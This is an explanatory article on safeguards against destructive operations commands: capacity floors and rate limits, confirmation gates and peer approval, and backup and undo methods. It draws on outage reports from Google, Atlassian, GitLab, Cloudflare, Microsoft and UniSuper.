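The rate limit gives people time to notice the error, and the floor protects the service if nobody does.

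The tool also has to check the limits and reserve the capacity in one step. If two operators ask to remove 150 servers each at the same moment and only the floor applies, each check passes because 850 would remain. Both removals then go ahead, leaving the service with 700.

At Twitter, an operator would sometimes remove one of the machines that stored internal message streams without realising that another removal was under way. Operators also entered the wrong batch size for rolling reboots, which are meant to restart a few machines at a time, and restarted too many at once. Twitter built a service that maintenance programs consult before they act. It applies a minimum number of healthy machines and a maximum number in maintenance. If it cannot approve a whole request, it returns a list of the machines that are safe to work on. Twitter said the service had "drastically reduced" incidents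 that affected the site, but gave no figures.

### SRSly, Google's safety-checking service

Google started a similar service, called SRSly, in 2009. It guards against automation carrying out destructive requests without limiting their size, as happened with the erased content delivery network and the switches wrongly marked for decommissioning. Perot and Schulman argue that safeguarding the automation is easier than fixing everything that uses it.

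Before making a change, a program calls SRSly's Check(Entity, Intent). The entity is what the change will affect, such as a rack of servers, and the intent is the action, such as a reboot. SRSly gathers data, finds the constraints that apply and evaluates them. It returns yes only if every constraint passes, and otherwise no, with a reason for its answer. It also records each approval, because enforcing a rate limit requires a count of earlier approvals.

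Perot and Schulman list five kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | Published example |
|---|---|
| Rate limit | Decommission at most 1% of a data centre's load-balancing switches per hour |
| Concurrency limit | Have at most 5% of a data centre's content-delivery machines rebooting at once |
| Sanity or policy check | Reboot a machine only if no virtual machines are running on it |
| Service-specific health check | Do nothing that affects Google Web Search if its on-call engineer was paged recently |
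| Automatic braking | Stop upgrading rack switches if recent upgrades broke some |

A concurrency limit protects less than a floor. If 20% of the machines have already broken down, a 5% limit that counts only approved reboots still allows another 5% to reboot. A floor counts all unavailable machines, whatever the reason.

Engineers can override SRSly, for instance to install an urgent security patch faster than usual or to prevent extra disruption during a demonstration. They can force an approval or rejection, disable a constraint, or change its settings. An override applies to a particular entity, intent, or both, and expires automatically.

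A bad rule in SRSly's own configuration might approve everything or block every repair in the company. Google therefore tests that requests still reach the right constraints, runs internal sanity checks, and divides the service into parts and updates them slowly. The slides also mention a "Big Red Button", presumably an emergency stop.

Perot and Schulman say that SRSly prevented many outages, but don't say how many. In *Zero Touch Prod*, their colleagues Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) use simple arithmetic to show why a large company might want such a service. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake that causes a major outage, a team of 14 has a just under 1.4% chance of causing at least one. For 1,400 engineers, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 75%. Training engineers to be more careful helps, but a check that they all have to go through can be improved once for everyone.

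### How CAPA controls changes

CAPA makes the check compulsory on Google's data-centre networks. Liu and colleagues describe three layers. Programs in the top layer plan upgrades, repairs and expansions, and the bottom layer contains the switches and the software that controls them. Only the thin regulation layer between them may change the network. The planning programs have to send it their requests, so Google doesn't depend on every team to build its own safeguards.

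Most operations must begin with a drain. Suppose a program wants to reconfigure the links between a data centre and the wider network, which four control domains share. It asks to drain one domain. The regulation layer checks that the program has permission, that the drain fits the company-wide rate limits and that the network is healthy. It also checks that enough capacity would remain, and if not, the request waits.

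CAPA then drains the domain in steps and can reverse the drain if a health check fails partway. Once traffic has moved away, the program makes its change, returns the domain to service and requests the next drain. Liu and colleagues chose this order because operations often have unexpected side effects, which do less harm on equipment carrying no traffic.

In most parts of these networks, three of the four domains can carry the load, so the floor is 75% of full capacity. With equal domains, the rule works out like this:

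| State of the network | Request | Capacity left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four working | Drain one | 75% | Goes ahead |
| One already drained | Drain a second | 50% | Waits |
| One broken | Drain a working one | 50% | Waits |
| One has lost a tenth of its links | Drain a different one | 72.5% | Waits |
| One has lost a tenth of its links | Drain that one | 75% | Goes ahead |

Unplanned failures use up the same spare capacity as planned work, so a failure automatically postpones maintenance elsewhere in that network. CAPA handles drain requests in each cluster network one at a time, so two programs can't both claim the last of the spare capacity.

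The floor protects one network at a time. If a faulty update went to one of the four domains in every data centre at once, the whole company might lose a quarter of its capacity without breaching any floor. CAPA's rate limits cover that case. For example, a policy can require 15 minutes between operations on the four domains and limit how many data centres may be affected in that time. The regulation layer checks the policies at every level, from a small group of switches to the whole world.

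In one near miss, a bug changed Google's model of every cluster network at once, so automation tried to reconfigure all their switches. CAPA let only a few operations through and raised an alert about the backlog. Those few caused no congestion because they had to drain traffic first.

In the other case, a program misread a database and failed to send new settings to some switches. When a later software upgrade reached those switches, they crashed on the old settings. When capacity fell below the floor, CAPA stopped the upgrade. A limit on requested removals would not have caught the loss, because nobody had asked to remove those switches.

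### Did CAPA reduce outages?

Liu and colleagues reviewed the serious outages that management operations triggered from 2018 to 2022. An outage counted as serious if at least one cluster network lost 5% or more of its test traffic for at least five minutes. They judged that 84% of these outages were, or would have been, prevented or limited by at least one of CAPA's mechanisms. Rate limiting combined with monitoring and automatic stopping applied to 74%, and the capacity floor to 47%.

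Those two shares together cover at most 84% of the outages, so at least 37%, or at least seven of the likely total of 19, must fall under both. The 74% cannot be credited to rate limiting alone, because Liu and colleagues grouped rate limiting with monitoring. They note that some rate limiting was already in place during most of the outages.

In this review, people who worked on the system judged what would have happened. Google also designed parts of CAPA in response to some of the same outages, so a good fit is expected. The 84% is more credible because, after an outage, engineers must eventually reproduce the conditions in an automated test and confirm that the new safeguard works.

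The yearly figures measure what did happen. An "incident" here means one cluster network in trouble, so an outage that affects ten networks counts as ten incidents. Liu and colleagues divided the totals by the number of switches at the start of each year and set 2018 to 1:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1.00 | 2.36 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Total duration | 1.00 | 5.96 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

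Between 2018 and 2022, incidents fell by 73% and their total duration by 82%. Both percentages compare only the first year with the last, so the huge outage of June 2019 does not affect them. That outage accounts for 73% of the five-year duration. If the same share applies to the normalised figures, duration without the outage would already have fallen by about two thirds in 2019, to about 0.35, and the later years would look less like a sudden recovery.

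The size of the drop also depends on which years are compared. Duration fell by 90% from 2018 to 2021, but by 56% from 2018 to 2020. With so few outages, a single long one can change the result for a whole year.

Liu and colleagues say that their figures do not establish causation. Google's customers would not tolerate an experiment that left some networks unprotected, and the experiment would need several years because a few outages are far worse than the rest. Google also introduced CAPA's features gradually, so the periods before and after CAPA cannot be cleanly compared. Liu and colleagues still attribute most of the improvement to CAPA because it was the company's main investment in reliability and its only one aimed at faulty management operations.

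That is a reasonable conclusion, but Liu and colleagues did not publish the trend for outages with other triggers. The case for CAPA would be strong if those outages had stayed level while operation-triggered outages fell by 73%, but if they also fell sharply, something else may have been improving the networks.

### When the information is wrong

A limit depends on accurate information about the system. CAPA lacked that information in the outage that began with a mistaken floor plan. As automation decommissioned working switches, the monitoring system also shut down the programs that test for packet loss on the servers beneath them, so it detected no loss. Liu and colleagues concluded that slowing the changes would not have helped, because the packet-loss signal that should have stopped them was missing. Checking that the switches were drained would have worked, since that check did not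 depend on the signal.

Another outage came from a faulty safeguard. A bug in how draining interacted with routing software caused a network to withdraw its BGP announcements before it had finished moving outbound traffic to other links, and the network lost packets intermittently for seven minutes. Rate limiting kept the fault from reaching more of the network, whereas at Facebook the bug in the audit tool was enough to let the command through.

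Capacity can also be harder to calculate than it seems. When Google's software sent new settings to a network's controllers but not its switches, the switches began dividing traffic equally among links of different speeds. Suppose one link can carry 100 gigabits per second and another 40. Together they can carry 140, but if each gets half the traffic, the slower link is full once traffic reaches 80. Google's floor did not account for this, so it permitted further changes until the network became congested. Google has since corrected the calculation.

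Wrong capacity data is common on other networks too. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) examines every major outage over five years on the wide-area network that connects a large cloud company's data centres. More than a third came from incorrect information about traffic or the network's layout. In one case, software built a map of the network before all the routers had reported, so the map left out about a third of the available capacity. The controller then routed traffic using only the capacity on the map, which caused congestion. The map had passed the existing checks, which confirmed that neither the map nor any region in it was empty.

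A floor that used this map would have blocked safe maintenance. The opposite error, counting capacity that isn't there, would let a tool remove too much. CrossCheck looks for both errors by comparing the controller's information with measurements from the routers. For example, the number of bytes leaving one end of a link should match the number arriving at the other, so a false map conflicts with many measurements at once. In a four-week trial on the live network, CrossCheck caught the only incorrect input known to have occurred and raised no false alarms. This is encouraging, but one detection is too few to estimate how many incorrect inputs it would miss.

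Faulty health checks can also cause automation to remove working capacity. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that later in that outage, working load balancers failed their health checks because the checking system had begun using new servers before their network settings arrived. Automation then took good capacity out of service, and engineers restored it by turning off automatic removal.

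### Damage below the speed limit

A rate limit helps only if a person or program detects the damage in time. Liu and colleagues use the term "slow wrecks" for changes that gradually degrade a network while staying within the permitted rate.

Cloudflare had an outage on 20 February 2026. Some of its customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to other networks. A new clean-up task was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left a value blank, and the server returned every block. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the task worked through the list for 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, and full recovery took until 23:03 UTC, more than four hours later.

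The task withdrew an average of 22 blocks a minute. At that pace, it would have needed more than three hours to withdraw them all, so working one block at a time kept three quarters of them from being withdrawn. But nothing limited the total number of withdrawals. A cap of 5%, or 215 blocks, would have stopped the task after about ten minutes, seven minutes before Cloudflare's engineers began to investigate. Cloudflare planned to add a circuit breaker that halts changes when they happen too fast or too broadly.

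Microsoft's Azure Front Door, which delivers websites from more than 200 locations, had a worse outage on 29 October 2025. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that a bad configuration went out in stages, in the right order, and passed the health check at each one. The checks ended too early to catch the crashes, which happened later, while the servers were clearing away old data. By then the configuration had spread worldwide and replaced the saved copy that Microsoft would have used to undo it.

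A floor does nothing until the system reaches it. Gaikwad and Gandhi (2025), in *ANSC*, describe safety software that, before removing a device, checks whether enough capacity would remain and refers the case to an engineer if not. Small losses can still accumulate until little margin is left. They propose rating each data centre by its margin, (available capacity − expected demand) ÷ expected demand, together with the chance of further failures. If the invented service expects to need 700 servers, its margin is 43% with 1,000 working and 14% at the floor of 800. They tested the idea only in simulation, but it would warn engineers before the floor begins to block their work.

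### When limits block urgent work

The rule applies to emergency repairs as well as careless removals. If capacity is already low because a faulty program is crashing servers, a floor may block the reboots needed to install the fix. CAPA also does not guarantee that a waiting operation will ever proceed. A program that mistakenly requests two drains at once can wait indefinitely for itself, holding up other programs until a person intervenes.

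In one Google outage, a configuration change left many switches unhealthy, and the routing software stopped accepting new routes. The usual drain commands no longer helped, so engineers had to find an emergency override to reboot switches without draining them first. According to Liu and colleagues, Google keeps separate break-glass tools for outages that disable its normal ones. Engineers seldom use these tools, so bugs in them can go unnoticed. Google therefore tests them regularly on a small scale and, where it can, builds them from the same code as its everyday tools.

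Only a handful of people could use Cloudflare's emergency access during its outages in late 2025, and the company widened it afterward. *Code Orange* describes backup access to 18 important services and an April 2026 drill with more than 200 staff.

A limit is weaker if it is easy to override. On 9 October 2025, three weeks before its worldwide outage, Azure Front Door's protection system correctly blocked some incompatible data. Engineers then cleaned up the stuck records by hand, which bypassed the protection, and the data crashed servers, mainly in Europe and Africa. Tiwari and colleagues say that Microsoft has since made sure nobody can bypass the system, even for maintenance. Google and Twitter chose to keep an emergency override, which is probably safer for a system that might itself break, provided that people use it only in emergencies. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest counting how often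 staff use emergency procedures when there is no emergency.

Slowing down changes also delays routine ones. Before the October outages, a customer's new settings reached all of Azure Front Door in 5 to 10 minutes. Afterwards they took about 45 minutes, including settings that a customer might need to stop an attack. Microsoft expected to shorten the time again once each server could first test new settings in an isolated process. Liu and colleagues measured how much safer CAPA made networks, but not how much work its limits delayed.

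### What a count cannot tell

A floor can stop some commands aimed at the wrong target. At GitLab, a rule requiring at least one healthy copy of the database to remain would have let the engineer wipe the empty replica but not the primary. But the engineer ran an ordinary deletion command on the machine itself, so the rule would have helped only if GitLab had required deletions to go through a tool that enforced it.

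Floors work best when the things they count are interchangeable. One working server in a large pool is much like another, so users may not notice if an operator removes the wrong five. Cloudflare's address blocks, however, each belonged to a particular customer. The 75% that remained were no use to a customer whose own block was removed, and even a strict cap would have cut some customers off. Similarly, deleting a single stored file can be a serious loss even if the service keeps almost all its capacity.

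Checks on the target can catch more of these errors. SRSly blocks reboots of machines that are running virtual machines, and Czapiński and Wolafka describe a check that prevents a service from being stopped while it is set up to receive users' traffic. Either check could catch an operator who names a live system instead of an idle one. But the wrong idle system, perhaps one that holds the only backup, passes the same checks as the right one.

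## Do confirmation prompts and second approvals stop wrong commands?

A confirmation gate holds a command until a person or program approves it. Unlike a capacity limit, it can stop a command that removes the wrong thing, even if it removes very little. How well it works depends mostly on whether it adds information the operator didn't have when issuing the command.

| Gate | What it adds | How a wrong command can still pass |
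|---|---|---|
| Yes/no prompt | A pause, and sometimes a description of the command | The operator still believes the command is right |
| Typing the target's name | A statement of the intended target, which software can compare with the real one | The operator copies the name from the screen without thinking |
| Dry run | A list of what the command would change | The operator skims the list or doesn't recognise the error |
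| Second person's approval | Another person's knowledge | The second person relies on the first one's account |
| Automatic policy check | Facts about the live system, and a rule to apply to them | No rule covers the case, or the check has a bug |

### Checking a command against the belief behind it

A yes/no prompt can help someone who presses Enter too early and realises it at once. It does much less for someone who has misread the situation, because they check the command against the same mistaken belief that led them to type it. If GitLab's server had displayed the prompt "Delete the database directory?", the engineer would probably have answered yes, because they meant to delete a database directory and thought they were working on the replica.

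Norman traces such errors to people's skill at making sense of partial information. Operators can misinterpret a system in a plausible way, which makes the mistake hard to discover.

In January 2018, an employee in Hawaii sent the public a false missile alert. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) describes this as a mistake from the employee's perspective. In Norman's terms, that means he intended to send the alert, so a confirmation prompt would have given him little reason to stop. The US Federal Communications Commission also criticised the software for letting one employee both issue and confirm an alert, and for using the same confirmation wording for drills and real alerts. Someone who meant to start a drill could have confirmed a real alert without seeing any difference in the prompt.

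### Repeated warnings

Confirmation prompts are easy to ignore because most commands are correct. If one command in 1,000 is wrong, an operator who always answers yes will be right the other 999 times. Psychologists call the resulting loss of attention "habituation."

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, measured something similar in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, whose software reminded them about vaccinations, screening and other recommended care. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year.

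However, acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. This suggests that the number of uninformative reminders matters more than how long people have been seeing them. The study did not assign reminders at random, so other differences between the clinicians may explain part of the result.

An operations team could apply this by removing prompts from harmless commands, so that the remaining ones are rare enough for operators to notice. The approval prompts that AI agents show their users carry the same risk.

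### Prompts that show the target and the consequence

A better prompt can correct the operator's mistaken belief by showing something that contradicts it. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in three online experiments. In the first, they asked people to review online games, one of which appeared to need a Microsoft program. For some participants, the installation window listed the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft". Some versions of the window blocked the install button until the participant had waited for an animation, moved the mouse across the publisher's name or retyped it.

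These participants were significantly less likely to ignore the false name than those who saw an ordinary window. The best designs cut the share of people who chose the less safe option by up to half.

In the third experiment, the researchers showed participants the same window many times with useless information in the highlighted field, then put essential information there. Participants whose window made them attend to the field were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those with an ordinary window. The participants were paid online volunteers facing an unfamiliar choice, so the size of the effect may be different for engineers, though the direction is probably the same.

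Bravo-Lillo and colleagues disabled pasting in the retyping version so that people couldn't paste the name without reading it. They expected retyping to be annoying and thought it might suit decisions where an error would be especially serious.

A confirmation prompt that displays the machine's name may also fail to stop an operator who is on the wrong machine. A tired engineer who sees "type db1 to continue" may copy the name without checking it. If the prompt instead asks "which machine do you intend to wipe?", an engineer on db1 who believes they are on db2 types "db2", and the software can detect the mismatch.

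A dry run, which lists the machines, files or accounts a command would affect without changing them, can reveal errors that a name cannot. A dry run of Google's script for retired switches, for example, would have listed switches that were in use. The operator still has to read the list, and a summary such as "412 switches, 412 carrying traffic" is easier to check than 412 names. The tool should then run the command on exactly the list the operator approved, since a new search might match something else.

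Software can make some of these comparisons itself. In 1988, a Soviet ground controller left one letter out of a command to Phobos 1, a Mars-bound spacecraft. The shortened command started a test sequence meant only for the ground, and the spacecraft tumbled out of control. Norman argued that engineers should plan for human errors just as they design communication systems to detect errors caused by electrical noise. A rule that blocked ground tests during flight could have stopped this command even if the controller had confirmed it.

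### Atlassian, April 2022

On 5 April 2022, the software company Atlassian tried to delete an old app from its customers' sites but deleted the sites instead. A site holds all the Atlassian products a customer uses, such as Jira for tracking work and Confluence for shared documents.

Atlassian (2022) explains that it had built the app's functions into another product and no longer needed the separate version. One team asked another to delete it, but supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of those of the app on each site. The deletion interface accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted whatever they referred to, without warning whether that was an app or a site.

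The script had already passed several checks:

- Peer reviewers looked at which interface the script called and how, but did not check what the identifiers referred to.
- A test in staging could not reveal the error because those identifiers did not exist there.
- A first run in production correctly removed the app from 30 sites, because the team had collected those identifiers before the miscommunication.

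The successful trial was misleading because it tested the script with different input. In the next run, the script deleted 883 sites, one after another, between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC. The first customer reported a problem at 07:46. If the script ran at a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then. Atlassian's monitoring had not detected the deletions because the script used a standard deletion process. Engineers did not connect the customer's report with the script until 08:53.

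The operators had also run the script in the wrong mode, which deleted data permanently. Atlassian said in a statement quoted by TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* (2022) that the script could instead mark data for deletion, which staff could reverse.

Early reports put the number of affected customers at about 400. Atlassian reached that figure by excluding its own sites, which left about 700, and then allowing for inactive, free and small accounts. Its final count, using its official definition of a customer, was 775, so either the estimate of 700 sites was too low or some sites served more than one customer.

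The first customers regained access on 8 April and the last on 18 April, after outages of up to 14 days. Atlassian had backups, but had never automated restoring hundreds of sites into systems that other customers were still using. Its first method created new sites with new identifiers and took about 70 steps. A second method reused the old identifiers, which removed more than half of the steps. No customer lost more than five minutes of data.

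A prompt that gave only the number of targets would not have helped, because 883 was the number of sites the team meant to work on. The prompt needed to show the kind of target and the consequence, such as "delete 883 entire customer sites, including all their products". An app-deletion job that accepted only app identifiers would have been safer still, because it would have rejected the list without relying on anyone to read it.

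Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletion of sites. By August it had also reduced the number of services able to delete sites and products, according to its *PIR update August 2022* (2022).

### A second person

Atlassian's peer reviewers checked the script, but not the part that was wrong. A second person helps most when they check the facts independently. Suppose each of two people misses a tenth of errors. If they work independently, both miss one error in 100. If the second person accepts the first one's account half the time, both miss 5.5 in 100.

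Researchers have measured the effect of second checks in hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check certain medicines. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, found that nurses in a children's hospital nearly always did the required double-check but rarely did it independently. Most checks were "primed", meaning the second nurse already knew what answer to expect. Primed checks reduced neither the number of errors nor their severity compared with a single nurse's check. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

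The wider evidence is limited. PSNet's *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* summarises a 2020 review that found only one high-quality study in which double-checking reduced errors, and none in which it reduced harm to patients. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed that there were few good studies but maintained that hospitals should still use independent checks judiciously. That is a fair reply, since a poor result for primed checks is weak evidence against independent ones.

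Some of the reasons nurses' double-checks fail would apply equally to engineers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, and list interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague among the obstacles. They also warn that each checker may leave responsibility to the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question senior ones. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, calls the second check "performative at best". One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", and saw no reason to repeat the whole process.

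For production commands, this suggests that the approver should see the operator's goal and a list of targets taken directly from the system. An approver who sees only the command and the operator's explanation is primed by the operator's reasoning before checking the command.

### Google's Zero Touch Prod

Google's Zero Touch Prod requires every production change to come from automation, pass software validation beforehand, or go through an audited break-glass route.

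Some of this work depends on safe proxies, programs that stand between engineers and the systems they manage. Google describes one called Tool Proxy, which runs command-line tools on an engineer's behalf. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a program on Borg, Google's system for running jobs across many machines:

1. The engineer sends the command to the proxy, which logs it.
2. The proxy checks that the engineer belongs to a group allowed to use the tool.
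3. If the command is sensitive, the proxy waits for approval from someone in a second group.
4. After approval, the proxy runs the command and returns the result.

The servers reject direct connections except in emergencies, so engineers normally have to use the proxy. But in Google's published example, the policy allows any command for the tool once a colleague approves it. The software checks who is making the request, and the colleague has to judge whether the command is right. The software would need a more specific rule to catch a wrong target.

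Google acknowledges that proxies cost money to maintain, that an outage of the proxy can block work, and that its access policies can contain errors. Engineers may also resist giving up direct access.

In *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, Beekley and Bird (2022), two of the site reliability engineers who keep Google's services running, explain how their teams choose among these routes. They prefer full automation, then a tool that guides a person through the task. If neither can do the job, an engineer may ask a colleague to approve a specific command, giving a reason for it, and can run it once if the colleague approves. Break-glass access is the last resort.

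In the year the team began enforcing this order, its use of individually approved commands fell to half the previous year's level. This shows that engineers moved to other routes, but Beekley and Bird gave no outage figures.

### The 13% estimate

Google estimates that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or reduced about 13% of outages, which is the closest thing to a measure of its benefit. According to Czapiński and Wolafka, staff set criteria for which outages were in scope, applied them to a sample of postmortems and extrapolated the results to the rest.

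They call the sample "statistically relevant" but give neither its size nor the criteria. It is also unclear what the 13% is a share of. Google describes it as a share of all the outages it evaluated, while Czapiński and Wolafka describe it as a share of all outages "in scope". If only half of the outages Google evaluated were in scope, 13% of those would be 6.5% of all the outages it evaluated.

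The figure combines outages that the programme would have prevented with those it would only have made smaller. It covers automation, safety checks and rate limits as well as approvals, so it does not isolate the effect of a second person's approval. Czapiński and Wolafka say, again without giving numbers, that avoiding outages saved significantly more than adopting the programme cost. The estimate is a rough indication that such controls can help with a minority of Google's outages.

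### Which gate fits GitLab, Amazon and Facebook?

Nobody has tested these gates on the three main outages, so matching them is a matter of analysis based on what each company published.

The best safeguard for the GitLab case is the automatic check that the PostgreSQL developer Simon Riggs described, which stops a wipe unless the machine is a replica. Asking the engineer to type the intended machine's name from memory would probably have worked too, because they would have typed the replica's name. A dry run would have shown about 300 GB of data in a directory that they expected to be nearly empty. A second engineer might have missed the error if the request contained only the deletion command, which was correct for the replica. Like a capacity floor, these safeguards would have helped only if deletions had to go through a tool.

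A dry run that grouped the selected servers by subsystem would have suited the Amazon case, because the engineer was working on billing and the words "index" and "placement" should have stood out. If the engineer believed the input was correct, retyping it might have repeated the error. A capacity floor would still be needed in case an operator approved the list without reading it.

Facebook already had an automatic check, its audit tool, but it failed. The best addition would have been a capacity simulation of the kind Subraveti describes, run by separate software. A second person reviewing only the command might have found nothing wrong, especially if it resembled routine maintenance. Facebook never published the command, so this match is the least certain of the three.

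### Delay during an emergency

Every gate takes time, which can prolong an outage already under way. Suppose a command has probability *p* of being wrong, a gate catches a wrong command with probability *c*, and an uncaught error would add *T* minutes to the outage. The gate saves time on average if *p* × *c* × *T* is greater than the delay it causes.

If 2% of emergency commands are wrong and a colleague catches half of those, a one-minute approval is worthwhile when an error would add more than 100 minutes to the outage. If approval takes 6.4 minutes, as the nurses' checks did, the error would have to add more than 640 minutes. Waiting therefore makes sense before deleting a database, but often not before restarting a single server. The 2% is invented, and the real figure may well be higher for someone tired and under pressure, as GitLab's engineer was.

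Beekley and Bird say that peer approval takes about a minute on their team. They give the example of an engineer who needs to move traffic away from a failing region because automation has not done so. Approval can be this quick only when a colleague who understands the request is available.

If the approval system is also down, Czapiński and Wolafka recommend letting an engineer ask to act alone and give a reason, which would probably alert security staff to review the action. If the proxy is unavailable, the engineer can request temporary membership of a group with direct access. During Facebook's 2021 outage, an approval system that depended on the company's own network would have further hindered the repair.

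Break-glass access can become an easy way around the gates, so Beekley and Bird restrict it to urgent incidents when the normal tools and peer approval are unavailable. A separate team asks for an explanation each time an engineer uses it. Beekley and Bird's team practises the procedure regularly.

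## How can a destructive command be undone?

A wrong command will sometimes get past every safeguard, and the damage then depends on whether anyone can reverse it. After its 2017 outage, GitLab chose to improve recovery instead of barring engineers from certain commands, because it wanted them to be able to make mistakes and "easily and quickly recover from them". It gave the example of rm, the Linux command that deletes files. Making "rm" run something safer would protect against an accidental rm, but not against disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data.

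Google's experience supports this argument. Liu and colleagues report that, as CAPA reduced the time lost to outages, new outages were almost always unique and hard to prevent with simple rules, even in hindsight, which made fast recovery more important. A good backup works whatever destroyed the original, including a failure that nobody thought to write a check for.

However, a backup restores only data. In the S3 and Facebook outages, the main harm was the hours offline, which no company can give back. Other effects leave the system altogether, such as a payment or a published secret. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring a system exactly:

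- Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
- The operator can write it back without needing another person to step in.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An easy undo can also make people careless. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that users who can reverse an AI agent's actions may have less incentive to monitor it. The same could be true of engineers and their scripts. It therefore makes sense to put the strictest checks on commands that are impossible or slow to reverse, and lighter ones on the rest.

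### How much data, and how much time

Companies usually set two recovery targets. The recovery point objective is the longest period for which they will accept losing changes, and the recovery time objective is the longest they will accept taking to restore service.

Suppose an engineer wipes a database at 23:27, when GitLab's engineer stopped the deletion, and the company has only snapshots to restore from:

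| Snapshots | Greatest possible loss | Average loss | Loss at 23:27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, at 01:00 | 24 hours | 12 hours | 22 hours 27 minutes |
| Hourly, on the hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 27 minutes |

The averages assume that a wipe is equally likely at any time of day.

More frequent snapshots do not make restoration faster. GitLab's disks were limited to 60 megabits per second, and copying 300 GB at that speed takes at least 11 hours. Copying it at 1 gigabit per second takes 40 minutes. Hourly snapshots alone would have reduced GitLab's data loss to less than an hour, but the site would still have been offline for most of a day.

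A company also has to decide how long to keep its snapshots. If it keeps only the last 48 hourly ones and notices a deletion after three days, none of them will contain the missing data. The system in *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) had room for 31 snapshots. It kept up to 20 from the past day and spread the others over as much as a month.

### What each method protects against

| Method | How it works | Useful against | Weakness |
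|---|---|---|---|
| Soft deletion | Hides an item and erases it after a waiting period | Deleting the wrong item | Commands that bypass it, and errors noticed too late |
| Snapshot | Saves the state of a disk or database at one moment | Bulk deletions and bad upgrades | Loses later changes |
| Point-in-time recovery | Restores a full copy, then replays a log of changes up to a chosen moment | Errors whose time is known | Needs a complete log |
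| Separate backup | Keeps a copy elsewhere, under different credentials | Loss of a whole machine or account | Can be old, and slow to copy back |
| Configuration rollback | Reapplies earlier settings | Wrong settings | Cannot bring back deleted data |

Soft deletion would have let GitLab restore the projects of an employee whose account a colleague accidentally scheduled for removal. It offers less protection if permanent deletion is just as easy to choose. Atlassian's script offered both modes, and its operators ran the permanent one. Soft deletion inside a database also can't restore data if an engineer deletes the database's underlying files.

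Point-in-time recovery can reduce data loss to minutes or less, but only if the log survives. PostgreSQL ordinarily keeps its recent log in the same data directory that GitLab's engineer wiped, so a company has to keep copying the log to another machine. Engineers must also stop replaying the log just before the error. If someone deletes a table at 14:05 and the replay continues to 14:06, the database will delete the table again.

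Restoring an earlier state can also destroy good work. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, a snapshot restored a file exactly but erased edits that another person had made since. A tool that merged the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In another test, removing a newly created table made a database look as it had before, but also erased a row that someone else had added.

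An account that can delete both the original and its backup can destroy both with one script, so deleting backups should require different credentials from the ones an engineer uses every day.

Configuration rollback is often the quickest method, because the earlier settings are small and may already be on the machines. But Liu and colleagues note that when many changes are under way, operators can't always tell which one to reverse. CAPA could automatically reverse a drain only while it was still in progress, and Google was working to extend automatic reversal to later steps.

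### UniSuper, May 2024

In May 2024 the Australian pension fund UniSuper lost a private cloud, a group of machines that Google ran for it. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the loss to early 2023, when Google's operators set up the private cloud with an internal tool and left one input blank. The system defaulted to a fixed one-year term, a behavior that was unknown at the time, and deleted the private cloud after the term ended.

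The system followed its records, but no operator had chosen the term or asked for a deletion, so this is a borderline case of faithful execution. UniSuper got no warning because Google sent notices only before deletions that customers had requested. Google Cloud wrote that it protects its services with soft deletion, advance notice and human review "as appropriate", but did not say whether soft deletion covered this private cloud. If the system had switched the machines off a month before erasing them, UniSuper would have noticed the outage and Google could probably have switched them back on.

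UniSuper's other private clouds survived, as did its backups in Google Cloud Storage, a separate service in the same region. Google did not explain why, but the expired term probably applied only to the one private cloud. Google said these backups and third-party backup software helped speed up the restoration. TechSpot reported that UniSuper had lost access to its backups too, but Google's account is better evidence, and UniSuper (2024) refers readers to it as a clarification of the companies' earlier joint statement.

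Even with working backups, full restoration took until 15 May, 13 days after the outage began, according to TechSpot. Staff had to recover data and rebuild network settings, security settings and applications. iTnews' *UniSuper private cloud, secondary systems taken out* (2024) reports that members were due to regain some services from 9 May, at first with balances dated 29 April. Trading had continued, and UniSuper expected to update the balances once its systems were back, so the old figures did not mean that ten days of investment records were gone.

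Google retired the internal tool, checked all its other private clouds for the same problem and corrected the behaviour that had scheduled the deletion.

### Practising the recovery

A restore test would have revealed GitLab's missing backups on the first attempt. Restoring one small sample would not be enough to catch Atlassian's problem, which was that it had backups but no automated way to restore hundreds of customers at once, so some waited two weeks. A useful test restores a realistic amount of data, checks that the service works with it, and records how long everything takes.

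The people restoring a system also need tools that work during the outage. GitLab develops its software and website on GitLab.com, but it could still publish news of its outage because it had a separate, private installation, normally reserved for sensitive work such as security releases. Facebook's outage locked engineers out of the network they had to repair.

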